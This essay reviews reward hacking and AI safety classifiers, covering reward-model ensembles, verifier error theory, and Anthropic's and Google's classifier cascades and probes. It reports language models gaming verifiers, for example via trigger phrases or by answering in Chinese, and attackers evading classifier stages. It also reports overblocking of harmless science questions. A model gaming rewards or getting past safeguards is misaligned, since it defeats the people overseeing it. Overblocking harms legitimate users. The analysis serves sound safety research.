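Only the paraphrase penalty lowered accuracy in all four parts of RewardBench. Wu and colleagues also tested their model on versions of the benchmark with 28 kinds of alteration that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as typos and added quotation marks. On these, the hardened model gained three to four points in chat, hard chat and reasoning, but lost two in safety. The team thinks it lost ground there because its training data had no explicit safety examples. Despite its lower accuracy on the unaltered benchmark, the hardened model helped produce answers that a language model judge preferred in up to 59% of comparisons with answers produced using an ordinary reward model.

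Some of the lost accuracy may have come from recognizing the format of correct answers rather than judging their content. In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from more than 95% to 73%. A hardened reward model that ignores format loses the accuracy it gained from this cue. This could also explain part of the fall in reasoning accuracy that Liu and colleagues found, though they suggest that mathematics and code depend less on misleading cues.

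A cheaper method edits a finished reward model instead of retraining it. In many reward models, the score is the product of a fixed vector w and the activations in the last layer. *HARVE* (2026) uses a small set of good answers, each matched with one that exploits the reward model, to find directions in the activations associated with exploitation. If u₁, …, uₘ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the edited vector is

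w′ = w − Σ (w · uᵢ) uᵢ.

Activity along those directions then has no effect on the score. Across eight reward models, this edit improved robustness more than fine-tuning did and preserved general accuracy. It also removes any genuine sign of quality that lies along the same directions, so it works best when exploitation and quality are easy to separate.

### Pessimistic scores from several models

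A developer can also train several reward models and lower the score of any answer on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean of the scores, the lowest score, and

mean − λ × variance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance, and also tried the median.

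Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 8, 8 and 2, and all three give answer B a score of 5.5.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5.5 | A |
| Median | 8 | 5.5 | A |
| Minimum | 2 | 5.5 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 3.2 | 5.5 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | 5.5 | B |

B is the right choice if A is an exploit that two of the models scored too high, but not if A is a good answer that one model scored too low. Suppose A is worth 2 if it is an exploit and 8 if it is a good answer, and q is the probability that the low score is correct. A is then worth 2q + 8(1 − q) on average, which is less than 5.5 when q is above 42%. Using the minimum score is therefore better only if the low score is correct fairly often.

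Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the quality of the answers, which a larger reward model judged in place of humans. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for answers from their attacking model. This suggests that a penalty on disagreement mostly adds noise while a language model writes normal answers, and becomes useful once the model starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

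A simple example shows roughly how much this noise reduces accuracy. Suppose five reward models make independent errors drawn from the same normal distribution, and one answer is better than another by one standard deviation of those errors. A single model ranks the two answers correctly 76% of the time, the minimum of five 86%, and the mean of five 94%. Using the minimum instead of the mean therefore loses almost half of the improvement over a single model.

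Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both evaluated the answers that their ensembles selected, but neither group reports how accurately the ensembles rank ordinary preference pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues had a language model write 64 summaries of a Reddit post, or 32 replies to a user, and kept the one with the highest score. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected answer to one that the same language model produced without selection.

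| Score used | Summaries, 220M reward models | Summaries, 3B reward models | Replies, 3B reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean of five | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Median of five | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Minimum of five | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Pessimism helped slightly with small reward models. With larger ones, taking the minimum score was about two points worse than taking the mean, though still better than using a single model.

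Coste and colleagues put their reward models under much more pressure by selecting the best of up to 12,500 answers. In some experiments they also deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs. With these wrong labels, selecting by the mean score eventually lowered quality, as measured by a larger reward model, while selecting by the pessimistic scores did not. They acknowledge that using the minimum score can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

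Pessimistic scores also allow a much weaker penalty on drifting from the language model's starting behaviour. Coste and colleagues found that a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent a fall in quality. With a single reward model, they needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the language model so much that its final quality was significantly lower.

Every answer then needs a score from every reward model. If scoring takes 10% of the computation in a training run, using five models instead of one adds 40% to the run's original total. Coste and colleagues consider the extra training to need relatively little computation, because they fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from models they pretrained separately, which takes far more computation. When they averaged the scores of 3B reward models, separate pretraining raised the win rate for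 summaries from 87.3% to 90.0%. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating the uncertainty from a single reward model, to avoid the memory and computation an ensemble needs.

No way of combining scores helps when all the reward models make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant with an ensemble of reward models and found that about half its answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging removes independent errors but training still converges on whatever bias the reward models share, which fits these results.

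Rewards for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers in them. A summary that leaves out the figures can't get them wrong, so a language model can earn a high accuracy score by being vague. This vagueness is probably the closest thing to over-refusal that a reward model produces.

### What wrong verdicts do to training

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a *verifier*, which marks each answer right or wrong. It may compare the answer with a key, run a program against tests, or use another language model to judge it. Because the output is binary, a stricter verifier again produces fewer false positives (wrong answers accepted) but more false negatives (right answers rejected).

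Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarised a verifier's errors in one number:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

This is how much more likely a good answer is to pass than a bad one. The training method they studied samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark, and divides by the standard deviation of the marks, σ. On average, a good answer then comes out ahead of a bad one by

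J / σ.

If J is positive, training makes good answers more common. If J is zero, training favors neither good nor bad answers, and if it is negative, bad answers come to dominate. In this theory, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, so errors that leave J positive only slow learning down.

Suppose a strict verifier has 10% false positives and 60% false negatives, and a lenient one has 60% false positives and 10% false negatives. In the formula, J is 0.3 for both, but σ depends on how many answers pass.

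| Share of answers that are good | J / σ, strict verifier | J / σ, lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The strict verifier gives a stronger signal than the lenient one when good answers are rare, because few answers pass and each pass is more informative, but a weaker signal when most answers are already good.

Experiments on difficult programming tasks fit the top row. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that Rad and colleagues reached an accuracy of 16.0% when the verifier's errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6% when they were mostly false positives, both at a J of 0.3, compared with 20.8% for a verifier without errors. Real training runs end before slow learning has caught up, so a delay can still lower the final accuracy.

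*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports smaller differences. The best average score on the programming tests was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.896 when only false negatives were raised to 50%, and 0.878 when only false positives were. Each figure comes from a single random seed, and according to the paper, its comparisons don't establish that either kind of error is generally preferable. The whole range is narrow, since the score was still 0.781 with both rates at 50%, when the verdicts carry no information.

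The errors in these experiments were random, so a language model can't learn to cause them, but real verifiers make errors that depend on what the answer says. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier passed wrong answers if they contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a verifier that didn't have this fault. When the trigger worked only half the time, the language model did not learn to exploit it. In another experiment, which used a language model as the judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to approve.

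False negatives that follow a pattern do less damage, but they are common in simple checkers. One study in the review found that 38.5% of the mathematics answers a checker rejected were correct, mostly because they differed in language, format or notation. Correcting these verdicts raised the average score after training from 51.8 to 54.5. A language model can also learn to avoid such errors in unhelpful ways, such as one that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English answers.

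Correcting false negatives can take little extra training time. Sending only the rejected answers to a small second verifier added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The second verifier can only turn rejections into passes, so it may add false positives, and the study did not report how many. Another combination of a rule-based checker and a model added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

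Adversarial training can reduce false positives in judges too. One team fine-tuned a judge on phrases that had fooled it, and the average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But when the team searched again, it found new phrases that fooled the hardened judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### When a stricter reward improves the final model

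A stricter reward improves the final model if the model would otherwise learn to exploit false positives during training. It makes the model worse if the errors are mostly random, or if the good answers it marks down are hard to replace.

AceMath-7B-RM, a strict reward model for mathematics, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones in a test that Gupta and Joshi cite. Its J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, was therefore 0.59. A hypothetical lenient verifier that passed 10% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones would have a J of 0.80. If both verifiers' errors are random, a language model should learn faster with the lenient one and, on a fixed budget, probably end up better.

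Suppose instead that a certain phrase always gets a wrong answer past the lenient verifier. As the language model learns to use the phrase, the false positive rate on its answers climbs from 10% towards 100%. With false negatives still at 10%, J falls to −0.1, and further training makes the language model worse. The strict verifier is then the better choice, provided its 2% of false positives don't include an equally reliable phrase. Error rates from a fixed test set aren't enough to choose between the verifiers, because the language model's answers change during training.

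The right amount of pessimism also depends on how heavily the language model is optimised. Picking the best of a few answers gives it little chance to exploit errors, so the mean score of several reward models is usually a better guide than the minimum. Long reinforcement learning, especially with noisy labels, gives more reason to use a pessimistic rule such as the minimum. Adding examples of known exploits to the training data is often a less damaging first step, because it lowers the scores of those exploits in particular, while a pessimistic rule lowers the score of any answer on which the reward models disagree.

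How much a false negative harms training depends on the task. When many answers are good, training can reinforce others if some are wrongly rejected, much as Redwood's injury filter could replace a rejected sentence with another. On a hard problem, a language model may find a correct solution only once in hundreds of attempts. If the verifier rejects that solution because it looks unusual, the language model has no success to learn from until it finds another correct solution that the verifier accepts.

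## The computing cost of checking every exchange, and how it was cut

A hardened reward model requires extra computing mostly during training, but a safety classifier has to run on every exchange for as long as the product is in use. Anthropic has published the computing overhead for several generations of its classifiers. The first was a prototype that was too strict and used too much computing to release, and the last, from 2026, adds about 1% to the total computing used.

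### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, screen a chat model's exchanges with two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. One reads the user's request, and the other reads only the response. After each token, the response classifier estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful, and the system cuts the response off if the estimate crosses a threshold. Checking only finished responses would be simpler, but users would have to wait for the whole answer before seeing any of it.

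The team put robustness first in the prototype. They fine-tuned two classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that the classifiers guarded. Both covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team then offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and no single submission got even half-detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

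For the next version, Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. They greatly expanded the list of harmless topics used to generate training examples, and added more translations and rewordings. They also reset the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible within fixed limits on false positives, such as 5% of single-turn requests from WildChat. In a separate test, including the list of harmless topics improved robustness by more than 40%, because the classifiers could then catch more attacks without exceeding those limits.

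The new version also left out examples from automated red teaming, in which a language model generates attacks. Some of the supposedly harmless examples were so close to the harmful categories that they made the training data noisier.

Claude alone blocked 14% of a large set of synthetic jailbreak attempts, and with the new classifiers it blocked more than 95%. People did better than the synthetic attacks in a week-long public challenge, described in Anthropic's post announcing the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but then four participants got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

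### What the 23.7% and the 0.38 points measure

The 23.7% overhead is an estimate from prices, not a measurement on running hardware. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and found an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 response tokens. The first classifier reads the input and the second reads the response, so together they read an average of 19,930 tokens per exchange.

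Suppose that the guarded model charges five times as much for a token it writes as for a token it reads, and that a classifier charges r times as much as the guarded model for each token it reads. Then

overhead = r × 19,930 / (19,323 + 5 × 607) ≈ 0.89r.

An overhead of 23.7% implies r is about 0.27. Using the guarded model itself as the classifier, as in the prototype, would have meant an overhead of about 89%. Inputs make up 97% of the tokens the classifiers process, so saving money depends on processing inputs with less compute.

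The 0.38-point rise in refusals comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to 19 extra refusals. Anthropic called the rise not statistically significant, but that is limited reassurance because adding a classifier can only add refusals. If the team ran the classifiers on the same conversations with and without blocking, the classifiers caused all 19, and only the true rate of added refusals is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.23% to 0.59%.

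The classifiers in this test also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the full range of weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. Even the narrower version wrongly blocked chemists more often than the average user. In 1,000 conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% on its own and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions.

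### One classifier for the whole exchange

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began the redesign by attacking their own version of the two-classifier system. Its main weakness was that neither classifier read both sides of the conversation, so attackers could split the evidence of harm between the request and the response.

The team therefore replaced both classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*. It reads the request, then checks the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it, keeping the request in context. They didn't need a new training method, because the old input classifier already worked well in this role.

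The exchange classifier was harder to break, but it used 50% more computation than the system it replaced. The older system had checked responses with a smaller model, while the new one used a Haiku-sized model to check everything.

### A cheap first stage

The next step was a *cascade*, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate and expensive classifier. Only the second classifier can block anything, so the first can raise many false alarms without annoying users. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running each classifier on an exchange, and f is the share that the first one escalates, then

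average cost = C₁ + f × C₂.

In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first classifier accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of that total, which matches the share in the paper.

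The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but more than half of that improvement came from newer models and more efficient software. The new second-stage classifier, run alone on every exchange, used a third as much computation as the old exchange classifier, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade itself. The formula gives 2.3, so at least one of the published figures must be approximate.

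Any further large reduction in computing had to come from the first stage. By the same formula, halving the escalated share to 5% would cut the total only from 0.433 to 0.383, and escalating nothing would still leave it at 0.333.

A cascade blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it, which reduces false positives but lets more attacks through. If the first classifier flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the second flags 0.5% of those, the system blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges. If the first catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system stops about 93% of attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that an attacker who can reliably fool the weaker first classifier avoids the stronger one. They therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority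 of attacks from their internal tests.

### Probes on the model's own activations

A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again, although the guarded model has just done so. A *linear probe* reuses that work. It takes the activations that the guarded model has already computed and combines them in a weighted sum:

z = w · h + b, probability of harm = σ(z).

Here h is the list of activations at one token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, h includes activations from every layer of the model.

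They estimate the saving for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token, around 21,000 times as many.

Two changes to the training reduced false alarms. The first averages z over 16 consecutive tokens, so one odd token can't trigger the probe. The second gives each token a weight proportional to e^z, a method that Alfano and colleagues later adapted for their cyber-misuse probe.

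The second change addresses a problem caused by labelling whole exchanges. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraph before one becomes harmful. If all tokens had equal weight, training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm for that paragraph towards 50%. The new weights make low-scoring tokens barely count, so the probe can score the paragraph as harmless with little penalty.

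The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe stopped more attacks than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as many as the second-stage one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The paper doesn't report by how much.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone. It also worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's errors overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's. The team chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks it used to report results, which slightly inflates the combinations' results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

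In the final system, the probe reads everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The decision on an escalated exchange depends on both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Since the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives a total of about 0.055 × C₂. The earlier cascade's total, 0.433 × C₂, is 7.9 times as large, and the paper reports a factor of roughly eight. Escalation protects scientists from only some of the probe's false alarms, because the probe still contributes 55% of the final score.

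### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compared the four systems on computing overhead, refusals and resistance to paid attackers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (two separate classifiers = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts |
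|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The fall in compute is the clearest result. If the two separate classifiers added 23.7% to the guarded model's compute, a system using 3.5% as much would add about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The percentage would be higher for a guarded model that uses less compute, because the Haiku classifier would use the same amount.

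Refusals fell by 32%, from 0.073% with the two-classifier system in this comparison to 0.05%. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop because it starts from 0.38%, the rate for a 2025 system. The two-classifier system refused less than that one even though it covered more kinds of weapon. Thresholds probably explain much of the difference, because the 2026 team set them to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and the 2025 limits on refusals were looser.

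The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade, neither of which used a probe, refused the least traffic. The probe system's refusal rate was 0.050%, compared with 0.036% for the cascade, which would be 14 more refusals per 100,000 exchanges in return for an eightfold reduction in computation. The comparison is rough because the systems ran on traffic from different Claude models at different times. The probe system's rate comes from a month-long *shadow deployment* on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, a trial that records what a system would have blocked. The other three rates come from each system's first week in use. All four rates also include any harmful requests that the systems correctly refused.

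The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, and their 14 vulnerabilities fell at random among their 893,000 attempts, the last system would have had at most one about 15% of the time. The same calculation for the last two systems gives about 50%, so there is no real evidence that the probe made the cascade safer. The evidence for the redesign as a whole is stronger, because the three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large between them and the first system about 5% of the time.

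The attempts weren't independent and the contests weren't equal, though these probabilities treat them as if they were. For the last two systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. The time attackers needed doesn't show steady progress either. The only vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, while the only universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

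### Probes and cascades at other developers

Google DeepMind has also put probes into its public products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They note that checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model judge.

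Long prompts were the hardest problem. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted the scores of the few suspicious ones. Another design, which added up the highest scores in the prompt, missed none of these attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts was possible but took 22 times as much computing. The team chose a probe that averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average.

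| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Chosen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
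| Newly written jailbreaks missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

The probe did better than Flash on harmless security questions and known jailbreaks, but missed twice as many new jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade that differs from Anthropic's. A very low probe score clears the prompt, a very high one flags it, and Flash classifies only the prompts with scores in between. The cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which by the cost formula means sending Flash only about 2% of the work. The lowest error came from sending Flash 8% of prompts. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

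According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's two-tier monitors start with a fast classifier that checks the topic, for example whether the text is about biology. A second classifier, which needs more computation, runs only on sensitive topics. Because the first stage checks for the topic rather than signs of an attack, a disguise that leaves the topic recognisable won't get past it. But it also escalates every ordinary biology question, so f can't fall below the share of traffic about biology. The second stage therefore adds little computation on a general chat service but a lot on one for biologists. OpenAI has since built a classifier that reads activations, and Alfano and colleagues include it in their survey of probes.

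Academic results also indicate that probes perform well for the computing they use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. According to a summary of the work, the probes matched language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on unfamiliar data.

A probe that needs almost no arithmetic can still slow a service down. Alfano and colleagues ran their cyber-misuse probe on a working server with four graphics processors (GPUs), which released each token only after the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When they moved the probe to a fifth GPU, output fell by only 0.6%, but this required 25% more hardware, so output per GPU was about 20% lower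 than without the probe. That loss would be smaller if the fifth GPU could also do other work.

The same probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions at the more sensitive of two settings. Three language models that judged each session as a whole flagged between 0% and 0.09%. The comparison isn't quite fair to the probe, which has to score every token as it arrives, but it suggests another reason to send a probe's alarms to a second stage instead of acting on them directly.

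### Defences that reason or run several copies

Some classifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to do this, wrote an average of 233 tokens about each input and 250 about each response. The table gives the overhead, assuming that the classifier costs as much per token as the guarded model and that, as before, writing a token costs five times as much as reading one.

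| Classifier | Average Claude.ai exchange | 200-token question, 600-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its verdict at once | 89% | 25% |
| Reasons first | 100% | 100% |

The average Claude.ai exchange has a long input, and reading it already takes so much compute that reasoning before the verdict adds little to the total. For a short question, though, reasoning quadruples the overhead. Reasoning also delays the verdict, which matters more to a user waiting for an answer than the extra compute does.

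Researchers have tried to keep the benefit of reasoning without making the classifier write it out. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a safety classifier in stages to carry out the reasoning steps in its internal activations. It matched the accuracy of a comparable classifier that reasons in text, ran 12.9 times as fast and used 22.4 times fewer tokens. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, report a speedup of 19.4 times over the reasoning model they used as a teacher. Their classifier can also reconstruct a written explanation when asked. They measured the speedup on one request at a time, and it could be different on busy servers, which process many requests together.

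Developers can also run the reasoning once, during training. Alfano and colleagues labelled their training data with a language model that answered a series of policy questions about each passage, over several calls. The probe learned from those labels, so the compute-heavy language model never runs in the live service.

Other defences run the same request through the model several times and compare the results. If five copies of the model can share the processing of the input, the average Claude.ai exchange takes about 54% more computing, because only the response has to be generated five times. If the defence rewords the request slightly for each copy, each copy has to process its own version, and the overhead is 400%.

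A cascade makes even these methods practical. If a lightweight probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, a reasoning classifier with an overhead of 100% adds 5.5% to total computing, and a defence with five reworded copies adds 22%. Users whose requests the probe escalates still have to wait for the slower check, and many of them will be scientists and security researchers with harmless questions.

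## Blocking harmless requests on purpose: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic's probe-based classifiers for weapons questions flagged about one in 2,000 exchanges, and any harmless ones were flagged by mistake. In June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers, which sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic chose to do this knowing that many of the questions were harmless.

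Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to organisations it has vetted. Comparing their test scores gives a rough measure of how much capability ordinary users lose to the safeguards.

### Why the boundary moves into harmless territory

Dangerous and beneficial work in biology often involve the same steps. Anthropic gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier usually has only the conversation as evidence, and the wording may be the same whether the user wants to make a medicine or a poison.

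Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and those that fall within a safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin protects against disguises as well as honest mistakes. Suppose that harmful requests score at least h when nobody disguises them, and that a disguise can lower a score by at most d. A threshold t then catches every disguised harmful request if

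t ≤ h − d.

The margin between t and h must be at least as wide as d, the largest drop in score that an attacker can achieve. The classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between t and h. Nobody knows d exactly, because attackers keep finding new disguises, so a cautious developer will tend to overestimate it.

A wide margin also limits the damage from small failures. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if that behaviour lies inside the margin, the attacker has probably gained only something harmless. Anthropic says the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this kind.

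Falling back to a weaker model makes a wide margin easier to justify. Under the rule that blocking is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × N, the nuisance N becomes only the difference in usefulness between Fable 5's answer and the weaker model's. If the weaker answer is 90% as useful, N is a tenth of what it would be for a refusal, so a developer who would otherwise block anything with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful should block anything above about one in 100,000. H also changes, because it should include only the harm Fable 5 could add to what the weaker model already makes possible.

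### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders. The table shows the rules for Fable 5 after its return in July.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, testing industrial control systems | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
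| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Penetration testers break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their requests resemble a criminal's, and they cannot easily prove in a chat window that they have permission. Schwarz's simple classifiers blocked most of the legitimate requests in such cases, and Anthropic has in effect accepted that result for the second category. The margin mostly affects the third category, which the company does not consider highly concerning, and to a lesser extent the fourth.

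These categories also affect what counts as an error. Blocking a penetration tester who has a signed contract would ordinarily be a false positive, because the request is harmless. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a later version, defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so blocking the tester counts as correct. The company could therefore lower its false positive rate by improving the classifier or by declaring more uses off limits.

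The boundary between the second and third categories depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no widely available model can find, and to let it find the rest so that defenders can fix them. In the company's example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 would have been serious because nothing else could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would not help an attacker. As other models improve, some of Fable 5's blocks lose their purpose even if the classifier works as before.

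### The June launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. In the previous month, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by transferring staff. The model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

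The company replaced its narrow bioweapons classifiers with ones that caught most requests about biology or chemistry. It was no longer sure that the narrow ones were enough, because well-funded attackers might want help with risky research and the new model could do more of it. Mythos 5 could predict, for example, how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. The same ability might help someone design a dangerous virus.

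In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" and acknowledged that they could divert legitimate scientific and security work. Anthropic later said that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. That would also have delayed access for programmers, lawyers and everyone else outside the blocked fields.

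The 5% figure is an average over all users, so the rate among biologists could be much higher. A session with one fallback also counts the same as a session with fifty.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous, undated test, gives some idea of what people in the affected fields experienced. It put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

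| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on the subjects the tester chose, but the pattern fits the launch settings. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, compared with nine of 15 here.

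The report on the test emphasizes that Fable 5 blocked school biology questions more often than virology questions. With 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten, so it may not be real. The high rate for school biology is better supported. Even with so few questions, the true block rate was very probably above 75%.

The tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and in this test each blocked question produced an error message about a possible usage policy violation instead of going to Opus 4.8. When several agents share a job, one such error can stop all of it. Falling back to Opus 4.8 would have reduced the nuisance considerably.

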